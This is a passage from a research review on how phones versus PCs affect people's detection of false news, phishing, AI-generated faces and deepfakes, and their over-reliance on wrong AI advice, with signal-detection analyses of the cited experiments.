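A stronger test would use messages that are definitely genuine or definitely fraudulent. Research on false news can separate sensitivity from response bias (also called the criterion) by asking people to judge both true and false claims. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill* (Gehle, Schemer and colleagues, 2026) compared countries and linked press freedom to higher sensitivity to pro-Russian claims and, separately, to differences in response bias. A comparison of phones and PCs could use the same method.

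### How long people look

Phone users might be less vigilant because they look less carefully. Researchers have tested this by tracking people's eyes as they read news, and their results conflict.

*News Attention in a Mobile Era* (Dunaway, Searles and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 115 students read a short news story on a computer, a tablet or a phone. Phone users spent roughly a third as long looking at the text as computer users did. About 84% of computer users looked at least once at a link to a related story below the text, compared with 54% of phone users. In a second experiment, 56 students read a different story, this time with a photograph, on a tablet or a computer. Reading times were almost identical, but only about 54% of tablet users noticed the links, compared with 96% of computer users.

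Dunaway and colleagues also examined web traffic from March 2016 and found that people spent less time per visit on news sites when they used a phone. The difference averaged about 16%, much smaller than in the laboratory, and people had chosen their own devices.

*Living at the speed of mobile* also reports that people viewed social media posts about news for less time on phones than on desktops. However, all 64 participants used phones, and the researchers compared them with people in an earlier desktop study, who may have differed in other ways. The phone users found the posts less pleasant and less exciting than the desktop users did, but were about as willing to click on or share them.

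Two other experiments did not find shorter viewing times on phones. In *Mobile News Learning*, researchers in Amsterdam randomly assigned 122 students to scroll through a copy of a Facebook feed on a phone or a PC. The feed had 19 posts, including six about politics. Students looked at the political posts for about 63 seconds in total on the phone and 61 on the PC. In *The Illusion of Truth*, Figl, Ernst and colleagues (2025) assigned 68 people to a phone or a PC in a laboratory and found that those using phones gave news posts more attention.

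Differences in the material could explain some of the conflict. A student assigned a six-paragraph article can give up partway through, whereas a post in a feed is short enough to take in at once. The equipment may also have contributed, since Dunaway and colleagues used one eye tracker for the computer and another for the handheld devices, while the Amsterdam researchers used the same model for both.

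Viewing time is also a poor measure of how well people take something in. The Amsterdam students correctly recalled 27% of the political posts they had seen on the phone and 34% of those on the PC. They correctly answered 27% of questions about the content after using the phone and 32% after using the PC. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people may spend more of their viewing time on a small screen just making out the content, which leaves less time for thinking about it. If so, the extra attention that Figl and colleagues observed may reflect difficulty rather than vigilance.

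Figl and colleagues also found that encouraging people to be reflective did not significantly reduce their belief in false news. Encouraging them to be intuitive tended to increase their belief in true news more on phones than on PCs. The study had only 68 participants, so these results are tentative, but they suggest that a general reminder to think carefully may have little effect.

### Larger phones and quicker judgments

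Kim and Sundar's (2016) experiment in *Mobile Persuasion* found that a larger phone screen encouraged people to rely more on quick impressions, while a smaller one encouraged more systematic thinking. According to Penn State's *Bigger smartphone screens can change a customer's buying intentions*, the researchers gave 120 students in Korea a phone with either a 3.7-inch or a 5.3-inch screen and asked them to find a bus schedule on a website. The website showed them a video or text advertisement before the schedule appeared.

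The students then filled out a questionnaire about how they had processed the advertisement, how much they trusted it and whether they wanted to buy the product. Students who relied more on quick impressions tended to have more feeling-based trust in the advertisement, and those with more of this trust tended to have a stronger intention to buy. Sundar suggests that a larger screen makes people feel more immersed, which can make what they see seem more real.

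This seems to conflict with the experiment described by Wadley, in which people's bodies reacted less to news videos on smaller screens. The researchers used a single monitor and changed the width of the video from about 13 inches to 5, so the difference came from the picture size, not the device. Both results could be right, because a larger video might hold people's attention better and also make them less critical of what they are watching.

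Neither experiment measured whether people could tell truth from falsehood. Kim and Sundar also relied on people's own accounts of how they had thought, and their larger phone would be small today. Their results count against the idea that people always think more carefully on a bigger screen, but they don't show that a PC, with its much larger screen, would make people even less critical.

### Why phone users might click less

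Liao and colleagues suggest that habit makes phone users less cautious. Ilany-Tzur and Fink found weak evidence of this. In their experiment with object pictures, people who said they used mobile devices more were somewhat more likely to click on the link, but the result was marginal and did not appear in the experiment with cats and dogs. Habit also can't explain why phone users clicked less overall. At most, it may explain why some phone users are less cautious than others. Researchers can't assign habits at random, so people with strong phone habits may also differ in other ways.

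A simpler explanation is that following a link takes more effort on a phone. Liao points out that a link on a PC opens in a new tab, while a phone user often has to switch apps. This would make phone users less likely to open any link, safe or dangerous. It would also explain why the students in the second experiment by Liao and colleagues clicked less on phones without reporting more suspicion.

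Ilany-Tzur and Fink argue that effort can't be the whole explanation, because phone users avoided more links than PC users only when the links were low-risk. If they were simply clicking less, they should have avoided more high-risk links too. But the evidence for this pattern is weak, since the effect of the device did not differ significantly between low-risk and high-risk links in the cat and dog experiment, and the difference was only marginally significant in the other experiment. Ilany-Tzur and Fink also point out that phones in the home networks visited safer addresses, not just fewer, but self-selection and automatic requests could account for that.

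The researchers' explanation is that risks are harder to judge on a phone, so people avoid them to be safe. Ilany-Tzur told IT Brew that mentally overloaded people tend to avoid making decisions. The experiments partly tested this idea by giving some participants harder pictures, such as blurred animals or money to count. The harder pictures had no significant effect on whether people avoided the link. However, the pop-up appeared after the last picture, so the extra load may have passed by then, and even the harder tasks were quite easy.

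PC users may also have their own reasons for clicking. Sundar suggests that people reading email on a PC are in a work mindset and want to explore further, and Liao suggests that they may trust their antivirus software to protect them. These explanations depend more on what people normally use a device for than on its screen, so they could weaken as people do more of their work on phones.

Some of the disagreement between studies probably comes from researchers measuring different outcomes. Phone users can read faster, find false news equally credible and click on fewer links at the same time. Only clicking requires people to do something. In the riddle experiments by Figl and Remus, where everyone had to give an answer, the device made almost no difference once the researchers had removed self-selection.

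### What this predicts for AI answers

Phone users' reluctance to click links protects them from phishing, but it could also make them more likely to accept a wrong AI answer, such as an incorrect dose of labetalol. If they ignore the source link below the answer, the answer stays on the screen, and they will usually go on to use it.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If phone users avoid links because opening them takes effort, they will open fewer sources and accept more wrong AI answers. If they avoid links because they are more suspicious, they might reject more AI answers, including right ones. Effort seems the more likely explanation, since phone users in the second experiment by Liao and colleagues reported no more suspicion than PC users. But the students were judging emails, and people may be less wary of an answer they asked for than of a message from a stranger.

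Some AI apps show a source as a small number or the name of a website, which hides the full address much as a masked link does. Phone users who can't easily see where the link goes may find it harder to judge whether the source is any good, even if they are willing to open it. In the experiments by Dunaway and colleagues, many people on handheld devices never looked at the links. An app could help by showing the address within the answer.

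An experiment could test whether phone users avoid decisions more than PC users or are more suspicious of AI answers. Researchers would randomly assign people to a phone or a PC and give them right and wrong AI answers to use in a message. In one version, the app would insert each answer unless the person rejected it. In the other, it would leave the answer out unless the person accepted it. If phone users tend to avoid decisions, they should keep more wrong answers than PC users in the first version and leave out more right answers in the second. If they are more suspicious, they should use fewer answers in both.

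## Recognizing AI-generated faces and video on phones and PCs

Several researchers have asked people to tell AI-generated portraits and videos from genuine ones, and two studies compared phone users with PC users. PC users did better in both, but it is less clear that their screens were the reason.

Recognizing that AI made a picture is different from checking whether an AI output is correct. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a dose of labetalol already knows that AI produced the answer, but that doesn't help them see that 500 mg is wrong. AI can also draw an accurate diagram of the heart, and a genuine photograph can have a false caption. But both tasks can depend on noticing small flaws, so the results apply best to checking images, such as a photograph that an AI tool has edited.

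### A portrait test with 1,664 people

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, ran a test on a public website from August 2025 to January 2026. Of the 1,664 participants, aged 20 to 69, 1,330 used phones and 334 used PCs. After four practice portraits, each person judged 20 more as real or AI-generated, one at a time, with no time limit or feedback.

Ten of the portraits were real photographs, five came from ChatGPT-4o and five from Google's Imagen 3. To make the AI portraits, the researchers showed each generator a real photograph, had it write a prompt to recreate the picture, then gave it that prompt. All images were 512 × 512 pixels, with a white patch over one corner to hide any telltale marks.

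Participants were right 85.2% of the time on average. PC users were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than phone users (95% confidence interval about 2.4 to 4.9 points, calculated from the reported test statistic).

| | Phone | PC |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o portraits labeled AI | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Imagen 3 portraits labeled AI | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Real photographs labeled real | about 85% | about 89% |
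| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.0 | about 2.4 |
| Criterion (c) | about 0.02 | about 0.04 |

The first two rows are reported averages, and the others are approximate calculations from them. The average across devices and the gap between them imply an overall accuracy of about 84.5% on phones and 88.2% on PCs. Half the portraits were real, so the accuracy for real portraits follows from these figures and the results for AI portraits.

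Labeling a portrait as AI counts here as rejecting it. Phone users rejected 84.1% of AI portraits (H) and 15.1% of real ones (F), so their d′ is 1.00 + 1.03, or about 2.0. PC users rejected 87.4% and 11.1%, so their d′ is 1.15 + 1.22, or about 2.4. The criterion is close to zero in both groups.

Phone users did worse than PC users with both AI and real portraits, so they seem to have had more trouble telling the two apart, rather than being more willing to accept portraits as real. They also answered slightly faster, averaging 3.2 seconds for ChatGPT-4o portraits compared with 3.5 on PCs, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

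When people in a group differ a lot in ability, d′ calculated from group averages tends to be lower than the average of their individual d′ values. This could affect the result for one device more than the other. The researchers have published the individual judgments, so anyone can calculate d′ for each person.

### How much of the gap is due to age

Accuracy fell by 0.607 percentage points per year of age on phones and 0.230 on PCs. Few older people used PCs, so age explains part of the raw 3.65-point gap between devices. Age would explain the whole gap if phone users were about six years older on average, using the rate of decline on phones, or about 16 years older, using the rate on PCs.

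If the two slopes are taken at face value, the phone's disadvantage grows by almost 4 points per decade of age, which would fit the evidence that blur and visual noise impair older readers more. But participants chose their own devices, and older people who take an online test on a PC may be unusually comfortable with computers.

The slopes may also differ because accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line with age. Among women on phones, it dropped by 12.7 points between the 40s and the 50s and by another 10.3 between the 50s and the 60s. Accuracy on PCs might drop just as sharply after 50, but the PC group would still show a gentle slope because it had few people that old. Women in their 60s scored 16 points lower than men of that age on phones. The researchers found no such difference on PCs, but the shortage of older people in the PC group makes this hard to interpret.

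People who were more confident in their ability to spot AI images, or who encountered AI content more often, were more accurate. On phones, these two factors statistically accounted for about a fifth of the decline in accuracy with age, with confidence contributing most. However, participants rated their confidence after the test, so finding the portraits difficult could have lowered it. By contrast, Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, found that confidence was high and unrelated to accuracy among 280 people, who were right only 62% of the time with portraits from an older generator.

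Very little is known about how participants in the portrait test viewed the portraits. They reported which device they used, and the size of each portrait depended on the width of the browser window. Kim and Kim did not control screen size, brightness, viewing distance or distractions.

The portraits may have looked about as large to phone users as to PC users. The phone used as an example earlier has a screen about 1,180 pixels wide, more than enough to show every pixel of these portraits. A portrait as wide as that screen would fill about 10.6° of the visual field at 35 cm, compared with about 10.5° on the 27-inch monitor at one image pixel per screen pixel. The website may have enlarged the portraits on PCs, which would make faint textures easier to see without adding detail. But if it didn't, picture size can't explain much of the gap.

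An age-adjusted comparison would weight the gap in each age group by that group's share of a common population:

Adjusted gap = Σ wₐ·(PCₐ − phoneₐ)

PCₐ and phoneₐ are the average accuracies in age group a, and wₐ is the group's share of the population. The comparison requires enough older PC users. If scores within an age group have a standard deviation of 13 points, measuring the gap between devices to within 4 points takes about 80 people on each device in every age group. The comparison should also account for sex and experience with AI. Some self-selection could still remain, so assigning devices at random would be better.

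Sütterlin, Ask and colleagues (2023) asked 163 adults to judge video clips of politicians, half of them deepfakes (AI-manipulated videos) with altered lip movements. Here too, people were considerably less likely to recognize the deepfakes on phones and tablets than on stationary computers. Without knowing how often people on each device wrongly rejected real clips, one can't tell whether phone and tablet users were worse at telling fake clips from real ones or just more inclined to call any clip real.

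Other large experiments help little here because they don't list the device among their participant details. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people and list their age, gender and ethnicity. Chen and Goh's *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) lists the age, gender and education of its 195 participants. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), an online test of altered faces, was open to any device with a modern browser, but its participants reported only age, gender and professional experience. Adding one question about the device and automatically recording the size of the displayed image would have made all these experiments much more useful here.

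### Lower resolution and heavier compression

Researchers can avoid self-selection by varying the video's resolution instead of the device. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) made low- and high-resolution versions of 160 silent face videos, 20 real and 140 fake. Each of 271 people rated 20 five-second clips on a scale from definitely computer-generated to definitely filmed by a camera.

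The researchers measured performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen fake video gets a higher fakeness rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. People's AUC was more than 8 points higher for the high-resolution clips. AUC doesn't depend on how readily people call a video fake, so this is good evidence that low resolution makes it harder for people to tell fake videos from real ones.

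The overall AUC of 93% overstates how well one person would do, because the researchers averaged about 17 people's ratings of each clip. Their d′ of 7.0 is also unrealistic. Based on the averaged ratings, no real video was classified as fake, and d′ has no finite value when that error rate is zero. Their figures imply that they replaced the zero with a rate of about one in ten billion. A more common correction, which counts half an error among the 40 real clips, would give a d′ of about 2.8.

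Compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its detail, can also make fakes harder to recognize. In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) showed 143 people, mostly computer science students, 60 still images each, taken from real and manipulated videos. Each image stayed on screen for 2, 4 or 6 seconds. Participants were right 72% of the time with uncompressed images, 71% with light compression and 61% with heavy compression. Assuming they had no bias toward either answer, heavy compression cut d′ from about 1.2 to 0.6. The time limit made no significant difference. The fakes were crude by current standards, so compression may affect accuracy by a different amount now.

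Light compression harms automated detectors much more than people. In *Why Do Facial Deepfake Detectors Fail?* (2023), a detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 61.2% at the same compression setting that lowered people's accuracy by one point. The detector relied on faint traces that people probably never used. Results from automated detectors are therefore a poor guide to how much less accurate people become when picture quality drops.

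People can be very bad at recognizing AI-generated video that has been heavily processed. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) asked 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 clips compressed between 1 and 20 times to simulate reposting on social media. They were right about 55% of the time, and the specialists did no better than the students. Overall, participants labeled 44.5% of the AI clips and 33.1% of the real ones as AI, so they could barely tell the two apart (d′ ≈ 0.3) and leaned toward calling clips real (c ≈ 0.3). But no one judged uncompressed versions, and the researchers also cropped some clips and changed the speed of others to remove clues, so compression may explain only part of the poor performance.

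Low-quality video isn't always harder to judge. In *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026), 100 people judged videos from YouTube and another 100 judged videos that volunteers had recorded at home. Each person saw 60 videos. Accuracy was 74.3% for the YouTube videos and 78.4% for the home videos, although the home videos were generally of lower quality. The types of fakes also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quality.

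Face size predicted people's accuracy better than blur or sharpness, neither of which was a significant predictor. For the YouTube videos, accuracy rose from about 67% with the smallest faces to 87% with the largest. For the home videos, the relationship was weaker and not significant. These are correlations, and videos with large faces may be easier to judge for other reasons. A face that fills more of the frame also contains more pixels, whereas a bigger screen only enlarges the existing ones.

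Poor video quality may also affect the criterion people use to judge whether a video is real. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 333 US adults a genuine two-minute video about viruses, either unaltered or overlaid with a faint, slightly mistimed copy of itself. People found the distorted version less credible, and a second experiment with a milder distortion also found reduced credibility. This suggests that a bad picture can make people more likely to reject genuine material. But people who are used to bad video may attribute a fake's flaws to compression.

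### The cues that survive

Shrinking and compressing a picture both affect fine detail more than broad shapes. They can remove skin pores, individual strands of hair and the faint edge where a pasted face meets the neck. The picture's composition and overall style usually remain.

How much magnification matters depends on the generator. Guo and colleagues found that StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021, often leaves tiny oval or diamond-shaped patterns on the skin that are hard to see without magnification. Images from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 have a polished, idealized look visible at a glance. Before training, people shown one image at a time were right about 65% of the time in the StyleGAN3 test and 88% to 89% of the time in the Stable Diffusion test.

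Guo and colleagues used images 1,024 pixels wide. Filling the width of the example phone, such an image would have about 97 pixels per degree, close to the average limit of vision, so its finest textures would be nearly invisible without zooming in. A small screen should therefore reduce accuracy more with StyleGAN3 than with Stable Diffusion, but no one has tested this. In the portrait test by Kim and Kim, phone users did about 3.3 points worse with both generators. Phone users who said they used texture as a cue were about 4 points more accurate than the others, so some texture was still visible.

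Low quality can also create false clues. Heavy compression leaves blocky edges in both real and fake video, and Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary camera faults can resemble signs of AI generation. In Chen and Goh's experiment, people who relied on facial appearance correctly identified 84% of deepfakes and 78% of real videos, while those who relied on production quality correctly identified only 48% and 41%.

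Lip movements are especially hard to check on a phone because they are small and brief. If a face fills half the height of a widescreen video, it would take up about 3° of the visual field on an upright phone 35 cm away, compared with about 15° on the 27-inch monitor in full-screen mode. Turning the phone sideways would make the face almost 80% larger. People may still notice poorly synchronized speech on a phone because they can compare the sound with the picture. But *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) cites research in which people averaged only 63.3% on videos that could have fake sound, fake pictures or both, while automated detectors scored 87.5% to 97.5%.

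Training can help people find the cues that remain. Guo and colleagues' training videos teach people to look at the background and overall style first, then zoom in on the face and accessories. With training specific to StyleGAN3, accuracy on single images rose from 65% to 79%. Zooming in works on a phone if the file is sharp and only looks small on the screen. If a messaging app has compressed the picture, zooming in won't restore the lost detail on a phone or a PC.

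## Experiments with wrong AI advice, and the few run on small screens

Researchers can measure over-reliance directly by planting errors in AI advice and counting how often people accept them. Most of the experiments below did this, but none also randomly assigned people to a phone or a PC. They show how explanations, sources and warnings change acceptance of wrong advice, but how a phone affects those features must largely be inferred. The one experiment designed around a small screen used a simulated smartwatch, and it did not separate acceptance of right and wrong advice.

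### AI suggestions on a simulated smartwatch

In *Less or More*, Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025) tested how a smartwatch could explain an AI assistant's suggestions in very little space. In a laboratory, 44 people watched 30-second videos from head-mounted cameras and imagined they were wearing the camera. After each video, the AI suggested something to do next on a device, such as searching for a cooking video. Participants accepted or dismissed the suggestion by clicking on a picture of a watch face, shown beside the video on a desktop computer.

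Each participant saw 10 suggestions with each of four designs:

- The watch showed only the suggestion.
- The watch added an explanation in ordinary sentences, which people could scroll through.
- The watch added four icons with short labels for the person's goal, activity, location and the object they were using.
- The watch showed the four icons automatically when the AI had low confidence in its suggestion. Otherwise, people had to press a button to see them.

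To estimate confidence, the researchers had the AI model make a suggestion and state how confident it was, then repeat the task five times with more randomness. They scored each repeat as follows:

Score = s·(c₀ + cᵢ)/2

Here c₀ is the stated confidence in the original suggestion, cᵢ is the stated confidence in the repeat, and s is how similar the two suggestions are in meaning. The average of the five scores is low when stated confidence is low or the repeats differ in meaning from the original. In a test with 27 videos, this average had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of how likely the suggestions were to be right. Stated confidence alone had a correlation of 0.17, which was not significant.

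The table shows how the three designs with explanations compared with the plain suggestion.

| Difference from no explanation | Sentences | Icons | Icons when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide (seconds) | +4.6 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Suggestions accepted (percentage points) | −0.4 | +6.8 | +0.9 |
| Satisfaction with the suggestions (7-point scale) | +0.5 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

People accepted significantly more suggestions with the permanent icons than with any other design. They found the icons less effort to read than the sentences, by about 0.8 points on a 7-point scale. But they tended to be less satisfied with the icons as explanations, and 23 of the 44 said that the icons or the connections between them were hard to understand. Thirty disliked the design that hid the icons behind a button because it took extra effort.

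The watch face stayed the same size throughout, so these are layout effects. The experiment doesn't show whether people would have accepted fewer suggestions on a larger display. Participants also sat at a desk and used a mouse, which is much easier than tapping a watch while cooking or walking.

Wang and colleagues report acceptance for all suggestions together, so their results can't show whether the icons increased over-reliance. The videos had no answer key, since only the person wearing the camera could say for sure whether a suggestion was useful. Half of the suggestions were high-confidence and half were low-confidence, so comparing acceptance between the two groups would have been a rough substitute.

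The same increase in acceptance could be good or bad. Suppose half of the suggestions are wrong, and people without an explanation accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Icons then raise overall acceptance from 65% to 72%.

| | Wrong suggestions rejected | Right suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Icons raise acceptance of right suggestions only | 50% | 6% | 1.55 | 0.78 |
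| Icons raise acceptance of both equally | 43% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Icons raise acceptance of wrong suggestions only | 36% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The icons make people much better at judging suggestions in the second row and much worse in the last row. Wang and colleagues suspect that the icons gave people less time to overthink and made suggestions seem trustworthy, and they warn that this trust may be superficial. The complaints about confusing icons also make it less likely that better understanding led people to accept more suggestions.

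Showing the icons only when the AI is unsure could raise or lower acceptance. If explanations make people more likely to accept suggestions, this design shows one when the suggestion is most likely to be wrong. But users who learn the pattern could treat the icons as a warning. Acceptance with this design was close to acceptance with no explanation, so the two effects may have offset each other, or there may have been no effect.

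### Explanations and source links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta gave each participant four right answers and four deliberately wrong ones. Some answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers reported acceptance of right and wrong answers separately.

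The d′ and c values below come from the reported group averages.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The values are negative because the wrong answers were more believable than the right ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right.

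Explanations mostly changed the criterion, as people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones when an explanation came with them, whether or not there were sources. Sources mostly improved sensitivity. Without an explanation, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased acceptance of right ones by 6. With an explanation, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only about 6 points.

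People opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, so the benefit of opening them is probably smaller than this gap. Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources tended to be accurate and relevant.

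An explanation can also expose an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers did not add the contradictions, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

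### Source passages and AI explanations

Reading a source can affect people's checking very differently from reading an AI's account of it. In an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), 162 people checked facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. For help, participants opened a side panel that showed the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs or a second AI's explanation of the answer. The researchers had told the second AI to justify each answer, but it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

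They reported overall acceptance (A) and the share of correct decisions (P). Together with the share of answers that were wrong (e), these give the acceptance rates for wrong and right answers:

Wrong answers accepted = (A − P + e)/(2e)

Right answers accepted = (A + P − e)/[2(1 − e)]

For the AI explanations, A was 86.5% and P was 80.8%, so people accepted about 60% of the wrong answers, calculated as (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3)/0.6.

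| Help in the side panel | Correct decisions | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 85.7% | 26% | 91% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 19% | 84% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| AI explanation | 80.8% | 60% | 98% | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The groups did not differ significantly in their share of correct decisions, and their sensitivity was similar. But people with AI explanations accepted at least twice as many wrong answers as the others. Their accuracy on wrong answers was 1.2 standard deviations lower than that of people with the full article and 1.8 lower than that of people with the three paragraphs. Because most answers were right, their readiness to accept answers did little to lower their overall accuracy. It would do much more harm if missing an error were worse than rejecting a right answer, as it is with a drug dose.

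Short passages may be a good compromise for phones. People judged answers correctly in about 33 seconds with the three paragraphs and 46 seconds with the full article. For answers that listed or summarized several points, accuracy was somewhat lower with the paragraphs than with the article, but the difference was not significant. Irons and colleagues excluded cases in which people had not opened the help, so the results don't show how many people would open it on a phone.

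### AI search and highlighted figures

People may accept wrong figures from an AI even when they are free to check them. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 90 US workers on Mechanical Turk five tasks. In each, they chose which of two cars was better for deliveries, meaning the one with more cargo space for its length. Participants used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. In both cases, the tool appeared to the right of the instructions and a notepad.

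In the first four tasks, AI users took about half as long as people using ordinary search and did equally well. The fifth task included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. In that task, 47% of AI users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

The figure of 47% understates how strongly people relied on the AI, because the AI gave some of them the right answer. All 27 people who received wrong information chose the wrong car, and none of them tried to check the figures with another search. AI users rated their results just as reliable as the other group rated theirs, so most were probably unaware of the error.

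In a second experiment, 120 people used AI search, and for some of them the tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less. For one group, it also highlighted more probable numbers in green. In the task with planted errors, 26% of people chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colors. Much of the improvement came from people who saw a red figure and searched again. But of the 31 people with highlighting who began that task by asking the AI to compare the two cars directly, only 15 made a useful second search.

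These warnings were unusually accurate because the researchers gave the model the true measurements for nearly every search except the first one in the difficult task. Red therefore tended to mark only the wrong figures. An ordinary AI app would miss some errors and flag some correct figures, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), however, people managing simulated vehicles did not use an automated aid more accurately when they could see how confident it was. The researchers note that earlier experiments found a benefit when people also had a second task. If the second task explains the difference, confidence information might help someone who checks an answer on a phone while doing something else, but none of these experiments tested that.

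Timing may also matter. In a drone simulation described in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), a constant display of the system's reliability did not correct people's tendency to rely on the system, but cues that appeared at selected moments did change their choices. A red figure in an otherwise plain answer is closer to a well-timed cue than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes is.

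### Search results with the answer or on another page

Phones often show evidence on a separate page, so it is useful to know whether it still helps there. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 US adults rate the accuracy of nine AI answers, three of them right, three slightly wrong and three very wrong. One group saw only the answers, and another also saw three Google results with each answer. A third group had to run a search, which opened in a separate browser tab, and upload a screenshot of the results.

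| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Right | Slightly wrong | Very wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results with the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Required search in another tab | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated right answers only 0.32 points higher than slightly wrong ones. The gap grew to 0.62 points when results came with the answer, and to 0.74 when people searched for themselves. The evidence was therefore no less useful on another page, but the experiment required people to go there, whereas a phone user can stay with the answer.

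Search results gave people limited help in spotting subtle errors. About nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, but people still rated slightly wrong answers at about 3.4, above the middle of the scale. They also gave the AI a lower overall rating when they had search results. Making checking easier could therefore make a company's product less popular, at least in the short term.

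### Answers about videos

Checking an AI's claim about a video is slower than checking text because the viewer has to find the right moment. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the US and UK questions about news and history videos. Half of the experiment used videos shorter than a minute, and half used videos of up to five minutes. The questions, videos and AI chat appeared on one screen. For one group, the AI was helpful in the first two rounds but gave plausible wrong answers in the third.

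In that last round, people answered about 45% of the questions on short videos and 60% of those on long ones without watching the relevant part. They got only around 20% of these questions right, roughly 30 percentage points lower than people who also had not watched the relevant part but had no AI. When people watched the relevant part, the misleading AI lowered their accuracy by 9 points for short videos and 5 for long ones.

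People chose whether to watch the video, so part of this gap may reflect how careful they were. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether the AI was helpful, misleading or absent. With short videos, people asked the AI and then checked the video for 8% of answers when the AI was helpful and 16% when it was misleading, so some people evidently became suspicious, but most did not.

The two helpful rounds probably made people more trusting, as months of good answers might in ordinary use. Short videos did not solve the problem, even though checking one took less than a minute.

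### Wrong suggestions to doctors

Expertise reduces over-reliance on wrong advice but does not prevent it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

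| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was very large in all three groups (r of 0.93 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum). However, Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never rated mammograms without AI. The gap therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any benefit from right ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and medical reasoning, adds that the AI made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings.

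A missing warning can also mislead doctors. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it had the unaided comparison that the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues lacked. The same problem could arise with the phone alerts for stroke, because a doctor who gets used to them may look less carefully when none arrives.

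Training may not prevent these mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI received either ordinary AI suggestions or suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. Doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately than the others. Both groups had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to AI.

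### The position and timing of advice

Prominent advice might be harder to resist than advice in a corner of the screen. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, *Automation Bias*, lists the position of advice on the screen among the design features that can reduce over-reliance. It also lists up-to-date confidence levels and giving people information instead of a recommendation. The results of Irons and colleagues support giving information, since people caught far more errors with passages from the source than with another AI's verdict.

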